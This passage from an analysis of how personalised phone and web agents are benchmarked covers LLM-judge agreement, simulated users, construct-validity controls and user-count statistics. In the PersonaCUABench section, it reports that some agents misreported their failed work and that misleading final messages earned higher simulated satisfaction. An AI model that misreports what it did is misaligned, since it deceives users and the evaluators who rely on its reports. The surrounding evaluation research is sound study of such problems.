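Ning and colleagues broke down agreement by type of criterion only for the comparison with the second judge. The two judges agreed on 95.7% of completion criteria and 95.9% of personalisation criteria, so preferences were no harder to judge here. This is probably because the judges could read the hidden profile and the intended values, such as a table for three at 7:30, which specified exactly what would satisfy each preference.

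Even this level of agreement leaves close rankings uncertain. The two judges disagreed about success on 3.6% of the seven agents' 910 runs, which is about 33 runs, or roughly five per agent. Claude Opus 5's lead of 11 tasks over Claude Sonnet 5 is probably large enough to trust, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's lead of two tasks over Gemini 3.7 Flash is not.

One judge's close agreement with people is little evidence that another judge will agree as closely, even on the same phone. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, built the simulated iPhone that iPrefBench uses and chose GPT-5.4 Mini as their judge. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, that judge agreed with people about success 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It disagreed on about one run in nine, compared with one in 33 for iPrefBench's judge.

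For KnowU-Bench, Chen and colleagues compared the automatic scores for 26 runs with the average score from four human experts. Scores that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge were closer to the experts' average than scores from rules alone. This is a reason to include the judge, but the sample is small and the average hides how much the experts disagreed.

Small errors still matter because KnowU-Bench sets the threshold for success at 0.99. In a task that only the judge scores, giving 0.95 to a text message that deserved full marks turns a success into a failure.

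### When people disagree

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM judge with six people on a measure called preference narrowing. The judge matched one person on 33 of 34 verdicts (97%) and another on 24 (71%), so a study with just one of these annotators could have reported either figure. Ning and colleagues had one annotator per run, so we can't tell from their study how much the 95.7% depends on the choice of annotator.

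Agreement between two LLM judges can't replace agreement with people. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which studies how people informally test language models, pairs of people agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and pairs of LLM judges 91%. When the prompts included requirements specific to a user, the LLM judges agreed every time, but pairs of people agreed only 40% of the time and people agreed with LLM judges 50%. The exact percentages mean little because the sample was tiny (24 comparisons between people) and long answers made the marking harder, but the pattern is still a warning that two LLM judges may share an interpretation that people don't.

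Sometimes a pass and a fail are both reasonable verdicts. If Ben avoids spicy food and the agent orders noodles with a little ginger, one careful annotator might pass the dish and another might fail it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies such cases and finds that judges that look best when annotators must pick one rating can be among the worst when annotators may accept several. Designers should therefore let annotators say that either verdict is acceptable.

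Designers also have to say how they count cases that annotators call ambiguous. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for its judge, but counts ambiguous cases as agreement. Suppose a judge and an annotator agree on 80 of 100 criteria and disagree on eight, and the annotator calls the other 12 ambiguous. Agreement is 92% if the designer counts the ambiguous cases as agreement, 91% if the designer leaves them out and 80% if the designer counts them as disagreement.

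### How the judge can change the ranking

Song and colleagues gave the same IBA-Bench outputs to three LLM judges. The table shows the overall scores of three systems that all ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

| System | DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | Qwen3-30B as judge | Qwen3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' own agent | 76.7 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Claude Code agent | 60.9 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Plain DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0 | 69.1 | 73.7 |

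The Claude Code agent beats the plain model by 2.9 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 is the judge, but loses by 7.6 when Qwen3-4B is. Both judges scored the same outputs, so the change comes entirely from the judge. Song and colleagues' agent comes first under all three judges.

Most of the reversal comes from tasks that ask for text. In writing and design, the plain model scored 54.6 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and 80.3 with Qwen3-4B. In daily consumption, where the agent fills in the details of an order or booking, it scored 76.9 and 82.3. There, it beat the Claude Code agent by at least 16 points with every judge. Judging whether an essay has the right tone takes far more interpretation than checking whether an order specifies mild food.

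Marking the outputs again with the same judge would not have revealed the problem. Song and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B five times, and the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.5 points for the Claude Code agent and 0.24 for the plain model. (It wasn't always so steady: for GPT-5-mini it was 4.64.)

The main results average the three judges' scores, which puts the plain model ahead by 66.9 to 62.9. Averaging reduces the dependence on any one judge, but two of the three are Qwen3 models, so their shared tendencies count twice. Song and colleagues' human annotators checked the tasks but not the judges' scores, so it is unknown which ranking is closer to the one people would give.

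### Does the simulated user behave like a person?

Ning and colleagues read all 89 questions that four agents asked the simulated Jordan, along with the answers. They checked whether each answer had support in the profile or the task's facts and covered exactly what the agent had asked. They found that 86 answers (96.6%) passed on both counts.

Two of the three failures lacked proper support. Both came in tasks with no ask-only details, where the agent asked an unnecessary question and the simulated user had to improvise. In the third, the agent asked for the date, party size and restaurant, and the simulated user also volunteered the time. This kind of error helps the agent, because it can then book the right time without having noticed that the time was missing. Chen and colleagues report no comparable check for KnowU-Bench's simulated user, which runs on GPT-4o.

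A simulated user can give correct answers and still not respond as a person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 language models in the same role. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information early and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

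A simulated user can differ from people more in behaviour than in its effect on agents' success rates. GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. But agents' success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of about 10 percentage points across difficulty levels, while the difference between groups of people was about eight points.

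The error can also count against the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A designer therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

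Both studies concern customer service, where the customer has to explain a problem. A personal agent mostly asks short questions, so the gap may be smaller. But if the agent asks a real Ben how many portions he wants, he might reply "the usual", even though his orders show no usual number. A simulated Ben with "three" in its prompt will say three, so the agent never has to deal with the vague answer.

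### Repeatable, agreed and right for the user

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people. Even when it agrees with annotators who apply the same written standard, they can all be wrong about the user. Suppose Ben's profile says he likes nearby restaurants. The judge fails the agent's choice of a restaurant two kilometres away in all five runs, and so do three annotators who read the profile. Ben might have been delighted with the restaurant, because he only cares about distance when he is in a hurry.

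| Benchmark | Same judge, repeated | Comparison with human markers | Comparison with the actual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPA-Bench | Five runs, 98.7% consistent | Three annotators, 100 traces | None |
| iPrefBench | Not reported | One annotator for each of 100 runs | None |
| KnowU-Bench | Not reported | Average of four experts, 26 runs | None |
| IBA-Bench | Five runs of one judge | None for the judges' marks | None |

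The last column is empty because all four benchmarks use invented users. Their studies can show that a judge applies a profile or checklist much as people would, but no real user exists to confirm that the profile was right. *FingerTip 20K* recorded real people, who could be asked to rate agents' attempts.

### A minimum check

A designer with a modest budget could do the following before publishing a ranking.

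1. Sample verdicts by type of step, with about 200 each for fixed steps, free alternatives and preference-determined steps. If agreement is around 93%, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Spread the sample over many runs and every agent, and include enough failures to test whether the judge can spot them.
2. Give each verdict to at least two annotators, who see the user profile but not the judge's answer. Let them say that either verdict is acceptable or that they can't tell.
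3. Report raw agreement, kappa and pass rates separately for each type of step. Show how often the judge was too generous and how often too harsh, because an overall figure can hide poor marking of preferences behind hundreds of easy steps.
4. Run a second judge from a different developer on every trace and publish both rankings. Where two agents change places, treat them as tied until people have marked the runs on which the judges differ.
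5. Read a sample of the simulated user's answers, including its replies to unnecessary questions. Have a few people play the same user in some of the tasks, and compare the agents' success rates.
6. Audit the traces that don't match the checklist, especially those that the judge failed although the final screen looks right. Ask someone who hasn't seen the checklist whether this user would accept the run. If the route is valid, add it to the checklist and score every agent again.

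## Finding out what a low or high personalisation score means

Suppose an error-free judge gives Ben's agent a personalisation score of 40%. The agent may have inferred the wrong preferences from his past orders. It may also have inferred the right ones but failed to navigate the filter menu, or had trouble with a cluttered screen, as it would have on anyone's phone. A high score can mislead too, because an agent that always picks the app's top suggestion will satisfy anyone with ordinary tastes.

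Designers can test most of these explanations by changing one thing and running the same task again.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they began to test constructs, their term for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl with formalising this idea. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models, which are often meant to test abstract abilities such as reasoning.

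For a personalised agent, the construct is roughly the ability to work out what a particular user wants and act on it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that can support a claim to measure something like this:

- **Content:** the test covers the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to measure.
- **Criterion:** scores rise and fall with an outside sign of the construct, such as the user's satisfaction.
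- **Convergent:** scores agree with those from tests of related things.
- **Discriminant:** scores don't follow those from tests of unrelated things.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses convergent and discriminant evidence to examine 56 AI benchmarks. The table applies the list to personalised agents.

| Rival explanation of a score | Evidence in doubt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't operate the app | Discriminant | The same task with every preference stated |
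| This user's screen was harder | Discriminant | The same fully stated task on every user's phone |
| The agent matched a common default | Discriminant | Users with opposite preferences, and an agent that knows nothing about the user |
| The criteria don't reflect what satisfies the user | Criterion | Ratings from the user |
| The users are too few or too alike | Content | More users, with a score for each |

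### The agent may not be able to operate the app

An agent that can't open the restaurant list will fail Ben's preferences before it can consider them. A prerequisite rule like the one in PSPA-Bench's judge prompt makes this worse, because one early failure also voids the later choices.

This is why Ning and colleagues left specialised phone agents out of iPrefBench's main results. Yet one of them, MAI-UI-8B, succeeded on every easy KnowU-Bench task that had a complete instruction. The apps and phones differ, but the main reason for the different results is probably the history. MAI-UI-8B had no log in those KnowU-Bench tasks, while in iPrefBench it often produced invalid actions when its input included the full log. A test of whether an agent can operate the apps should therefore still give it the history.

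For agents that can use the phone, researchers can read the failed runs and label what went wrong. Ning and colleagues did this by hand for two agents, using four types of error.

| | Only the user can supply the detail | The history settles the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the choice | Silent default: it books a trip on the app's pre-filled dates | Missed inference: it leaves the seating blank, though Jordan always picks a seat |
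| The agent noticed but chose wrongly | Silent guess: it books a car for four when Jordan's group is five | Wrong inference: it records a run, though Jordan has switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's 79 failed runs and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's 96. The remaining failures, about nine for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15 for Qwen3.8-27B, had some other cause. One run can contain several errors, so Claude Sonnet 5 might still have failed some of the tasks in that 89% even if it had known Jordan's wishes.

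The types also suggest different remedies. An agent that makes silent defaults has to learn to notice when there is a choice to make. Silent guesses are a problem of judgement, and Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user but then justified guessing instead.

Chen and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on KnowU-Bench's personalised tasks into four categories. Their percentages fit the 48 tasks it failed.

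| Category | Share of failures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient clarification | 66.7% | 32 |
| Partial satisfaction of the preferences | 27.1% | 13 |
| Navigation | 4.2% | 2 |
| Wrong preference | 2.1% | 1 |

Both analyses suggest that strong agents rarely fail because they can't navigate an app. But having only one failure labelled "wrong preference" is poor evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads histories well. KnowU-Bench doesn't label which details an agent can learn from the log, and its simulated user can answer questions about any of them. If an agent orders from the wrong delivery app without asking, the person labelling the run could blame either a misread log or a failure to ask. iPrefBench's labels distinguish between these two errors.

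These labels also depend on someone's interpretation of a run after it has finished. An experiment gives better evidence, and the obvious one is to state every preference in the instruction. Ben's instruction would become "order two portions of mild noodle soup from a restaurant within 500 metres". If the agent still fails, the cause isn't a lack of knowledge about Ben's preferences.

Shin and colleagues ran this control on all 480 web tasks in AdaptArena. They tested six models, three of which appear below, and varied only the information the agent had about the user.

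| Model | Nothing | Past sessions | Whole profile | The preference the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 12.7% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.3% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

When Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen-3-VL-32B have to infer the user's preference from past sessions, they score only five points apart and both look bad at personalisation. The gap grows to 42 points when the preference is stated. Qwen-3-VL-32B still failed 59% of the tasks in that case, so its low score mostly reflects trouble using the websites.

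A designer can adjust for this. Let n be the success rate with no information, h the rate with the history and s the rate with the preference stated. The share of the possible gain that the agent got from the history is

(h − n) / (s − n)

This share is 11% for Gemini-3-Pro, 9% for Qwen-3-VL-32B and 6% for GPT-5.4. Qwen-3-VL-32B has the second-highest share, although it had the lowest success rate of all six models when given past sessions. The figures are rough, since Qwen-3-VL-32B's gain from the history was only 15 tasks.

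The shares may be similar because the models being tested didn't infer the user's preference themselves. In Shin and colleagues' set-up, software retrieved two past sessions, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the tested model a summary of the user's preference. The "past sessions" column therefore compares how well different models acted on the same kind of summary, and is weak evidence of which is best at inferring preferences from a history.

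Agents often failed tasks even when they followed the user's preference. An LLM judge rated behaviour as fitting the preference in 22.5% to 29.8% of runs, depending on the model, but no model succeeded on more than 15.6% of tasks.

KnowU-Bench also compares clear and vague instructions, and Chen and colleagues report that strong models do about 30% worse when success depends on personalisation or on acting without a request. But the two kinds of instruction belong to different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. PSPA-Bench's instructions already state the preferences, so its scores resemble the control more than a test of whether agents can infer them.

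### Some users' screens may be harder

If Ben's delivery app lists four branches of a noodle chain and Ana's lists only one, an agent can pick the wrong branch for Ben even after he names the right one.

Park and colleagues isolated this problem in their October 2026 study by using matched tasks that didn't require the agent to work out any preference. They used ten simulated apps and ten invented users, with 120 tasks for each user, such as opening a particular chat and replying "Understood". Half of the tasks involved an item on every user's phone, and the other half involved an item from the user's own content. Half of the instructions named the item, and the rest described it.

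The six agents succeeded on 50.0% of tasks on average, from 43.8% for the hardest user to 53.1% for the easiest. The share of intermediate goals they reached was 12.1 percentage points lower where the interface showed user-specific content than where it looked the same for everyone.

Some of that 12.1-point gap comes from how hard the right item is to find, rather than from personal content. The parts that look the same for everyone are mostly fixed controls, such as the tab that opens the message list. The user-specific parts often require the agent to find one item in a list of about 20, which would be harder than using a fixed control even if every user had the same list.

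Comparing users on the same task avoids this problem. When the item and the instruction were the same for everyone, success rates still varied by 6.9 points between users, but chance could explain that. Each user's figure comes from 360 runs, and if those runs were independent, ten equally easy phones would typically show a range of about eight points. For items from the user's own content, where both the items and the screens around them differed, the range was 13.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

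The failed runs help show how other items on the screen can lead an agent to the wrong choice. In one, the agent opened a post with a title similar to the one in the instruction instead of scrolling down to the right post. In another, the agent chose the wrong video from a list where the right one was already visible. Both instructions named the item exactly.

Vague wording had a larger effect than the choice of user. Success fell from 59.3% when the instruction named the item to 40.7% when it only described the item. Personalised benchmarks rely on vague instructions, so some of their difficulty may come from working out what the words refer to, rather than from the user's preferences.

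Park and colleagues also analysed recordings from 83 real users of FingerTip 20K. The same six agents scored 4.9 points lower on stretches of screen with labels unique to one user. The tasks differed as well as the screens, so this result supports the controlled study but doesn't isolate the cause.

To apply the control to Ana and Ben, a designer can add the same restaurant to both delivery apps and tell the agent to open it by name on each phone. If the agent does this equally well for both, a gap between their personalisation scores probably has another cause. The designer should also report how many tasks the agent completes for all users, because the average success rate can rise while that number falls. In Park and colleagues' study, training on demonstrations raised one model's success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of task types on which it succeeded for all ten users fell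 from 22.5% to 20.0%.

### The agent may have matched a common default

An agent can also get a high score without using anything it knows about the user. If most users in a benchmark like mild food, an agent that always orders a popular mild dish will do well. It may be a decent assistant for those users, but its score isn't evidence that it personalises its choices.

A designer can find out what a personalisation score means by giving the same task to users with opposite preferences. Suppose Ben always orders mild food and Ana always orders spicy food. Each says "order me dinner" on the same ten evenings. The screens are identical for both users each evening, and only their activity histories differ. One agent reads the history, while another ignores it and orders the app's top suggestion, which is mild on eight evenings.

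| Agent | Right for Ben | Right for Ana | Average | Right for both on the same evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the top suggestion | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Reads the history | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | 6 of 10 |

If Ben were the only user, both agents would score 80%. Adding Ana makes their scores differ. No dish is both mild and spicy, so an agent that makes the same choice for both users can be right for at most one of them, and its average can't exceed 50%.

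The last column is harder to interpret when an agent's choices vary from run to run. If an agent ignores the user and orders something mild with probability p, it is right for both with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 25%, so a pair score of 20% could be luck.

Lin and colleagues ran a version of this test in their privacy study, but they told the agent which kind of user it was serving. Shin and colleagues ran a similar test in which they gave an agent the history of a user with conflicting preferences. Its success rate fell to the level it reached with no history.

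The second control is a user-blind baseline, the score of an agent that knows nothing about the user. In AdaptArena, the six models scored between 7.3% and 9.2% without user history. Default choices alone therefore couldn't produce a high score there, but they could account for nearly half of Gemini-3-Pro's 15.6%.

iPrefBench seems easier to do well on without knowing Jordan. With no history, Qwen3.8-27B still scored 35% on inferable details, more than half of the 63% it reached with the most relevant events. If b is the baseline and s the score, the agent gained (s − b)/(1 − b) of what was left to gain, which here is 28/65, or 43%.

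The true baseline is probably lower than 35%, because the agent without a history could still ask the simulated user questions. A cleaner baseline would also make the simulated user refuse to answer, as in AppWorld-UL's check. Ning and colleagues chose values that differ from the app's defaults only for ask-only details, so this precaution doesn't protect the inferable ones.

### The criteria may not match the user's satisfaction

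An agent can meet every criterion and still annoy its user, or be marked as failing a task because it did exactly what the user asked. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured both task completion and satisfaction for agents that operate a web browser.

The evaluation used 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and 44 invented users in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. A language model played each user. Given the user's profile and the task's original instruction, it wrote a request as that user would phrase it. The agent saw only this request and could ask up to five questions.

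On average, nine agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements when they received the original instruction and 44.1% when they received a user's version. To find out where the requirements went missing, Li and colleagues gave each one three labels:

- **Raised:** the user mentioned it, or confirmed it when the agent asked.
- **Engaged:** the agent acted on it, correctly or not.
- **Met:** the result satisfied it.

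In 1,230 runs, the agent scored lower with the user's version of the instruction than with the original. Li and colleagues attributed each lower score to one main cause.

| Main cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user raised but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never raised the requirements the agent missed | 17.1% |
| The user had asked for a draft or a review, so the agent rightly stopped before the final step | 11.2% |
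| The agent stopped early for its own reasons | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement the user had raised | 2.1% |

The user-requested stops are the clearest case of good service getting a low score. If Ben says "show me the basket before you pay", an agent that stops at the basket has served him well, but a completion criterion written for "order dinner" would fail it. Together with the requirements that users never raised, such stops account for 28% of the runs that lost points.

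After each run, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Of the 646 runs that met every requirement of a user's version of the instruction, 62.7% got a 5 and 25.9% got 3 or lower. With the original instruction, 84.1% of fully successful runs got a 5.

Part of this difference may come from the raters. The model rated runs on the original instruction without playing a particular user, and some of the simulated users were harder to please than others. Simulated young adults gave a 5 to 76.3% of fully successful runs, while simulated practical users gave a 5 to 54.9%. The main point still holds, because a quarter of the fully successful runs left the simulated user lukewarm or worse.

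In a case close to Ben's dinner, a practical user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. It met three of the four requirements, but the user gave it 2 out of 5 and blamed the list of options.

A benchmark that reports only completion can also miss an improvement. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the users' profiles, it wrote longer answers for the experts in tasks that involved finding information. The experts' satisfaction rose by 0.34 points, but completion didn't improve.

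The opposite error was common too. In 56% of 800 runs that failed to change a website as the task required, the simulated user thought the agent had finished the job. This fell to 27% once the user saw what had changed on the site. Some agents had misreported what they did. Excluding runs stopped at the user's request, failed runs with a misleading final message got an average rating of 3.47, against 3.13 for those with an accurate one. A benchmark that scores user satisfaction before the user checks the result could therefore reward an agent for hiding its failures.

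Ratings after the check are also flawed. The simulated user still had the original instruction, which told the agent to submit something, so it marked down agents that had stopped when it asked them to. The share of those runs it judged finished fell from 62% to 7% after the check.

These ratings are also noisy. In a hiring task, the same older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Two agents stopped before sending it, but one got 5 out of 5 and the other got 2. When two people rated a sample of runs, each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time and came within a point of it nearly 80% of the time. Averages over hundreds of runs are more useful than any single rating, but Li and colleagues warn that simulated users' ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

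A designer with access to real users can score each run against what the user asked for and have the user rate their satisfaction twice, once when the agent reports back and again after they have seen the result. If satisfaction is low despite a full score, the criteria probably omit something the user wanted. If satisfaction is high despite a low score, the criteria may include things the user didn't want, or the agent may have misled the user.

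### The users may be too few or too alike

iPrefBench has one user, KnowU-Bench has four and PSPA-Bench has 100. More tasks can't fully make up for having few users. Suppose a benchmark has u users with m pass-or-fail tasks each. If σᵤ is the spread of an agent's true scores across users and σₜ is the spread of results within one user's tasks, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σᵤ²/u + σₜ²/(um))

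The table shows the result for a budget of 200 tasks, with σᵤ at 10 percentage points and σₜ at 50.

| Users | Tasks for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10.6 points |
| 4 | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 2 | 3.7 points |

With one user, almost all the uncertainty comes from who that user happens to be. The formula also assumes that the users are a random sample of the people the agent will serve, which isn't true in any of these benchmarks.

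A single user is still enough for some conclusions. The gap between inferable and ask-only details can't come from differences between people, because every iPrefBench task concerns Jordan. The tasks also cover Jordan thoroughly, drawing on 67 of the 92 entries in the hidden profile. The benchmark can show that an agent asks Jordan too few questions, but not whether the agent would do better or worse for someone with less regular habits.

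Testing with four users can show that an agent's performance depends on the person. In KnowU-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score stayed between 72% and 79% for all four roles, while Seed 2.0 Pro's fell from 71% for the researcher to 49% for the grandmother. That drop is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that Seed 2.0 Pro serves older people badly. The benchmark has only one grandmother, and her tasks may have been harder, since many tasks exist only for some of the roles.

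With 100 generated users, a benchmark can cover many more combinations of tastes, and one odd profile has little effect on the average. PSPA-Bench's result therefore supports a claim about the mix of users that its generator produces. That mix is less varied than 100 real people would be, because one procedure generated every profile, and any habit it left out is missing from all of them.

PersonaCUABench's 44 users fall into four groups that differ in age, education, income, seniority and time pressure all at once, so the older adults' low completion rate (40.2%, against 50.4% for experts) can't be attributed to age. The users' writing also varied less than their profiles. A judge found clear evidence of only 15.4% of the profile traits it looked for, and no sign of the accessibility trait in 95% of cases.

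*UserToolBench* (2026) tests how an agent chooses software tools when the user's profile is hidden. It treats results from invented users as controlled evidence about the agent's decisions, not as a full estimate of how the agent would perform in real use. That seems right for all of these benchmarks.

A designer could take the mix of users from real logs and then write a detailed history for each user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 chatbot test cases built from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. Each case has a profile with seven broad categories, such as age band, type of area and how often the person gives feedback, but these wouldn't show whether Ben likes chilli. The cases come from conversations that users had marked as bad, so they aren't a cross-section of ordinary use either.

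The designer can publish a score for each user and then recalculate the ranking several times, leaving out a different user each time. If leaving out one user makes two agents swap places, the benchmark has too few users to determine which agent is better.
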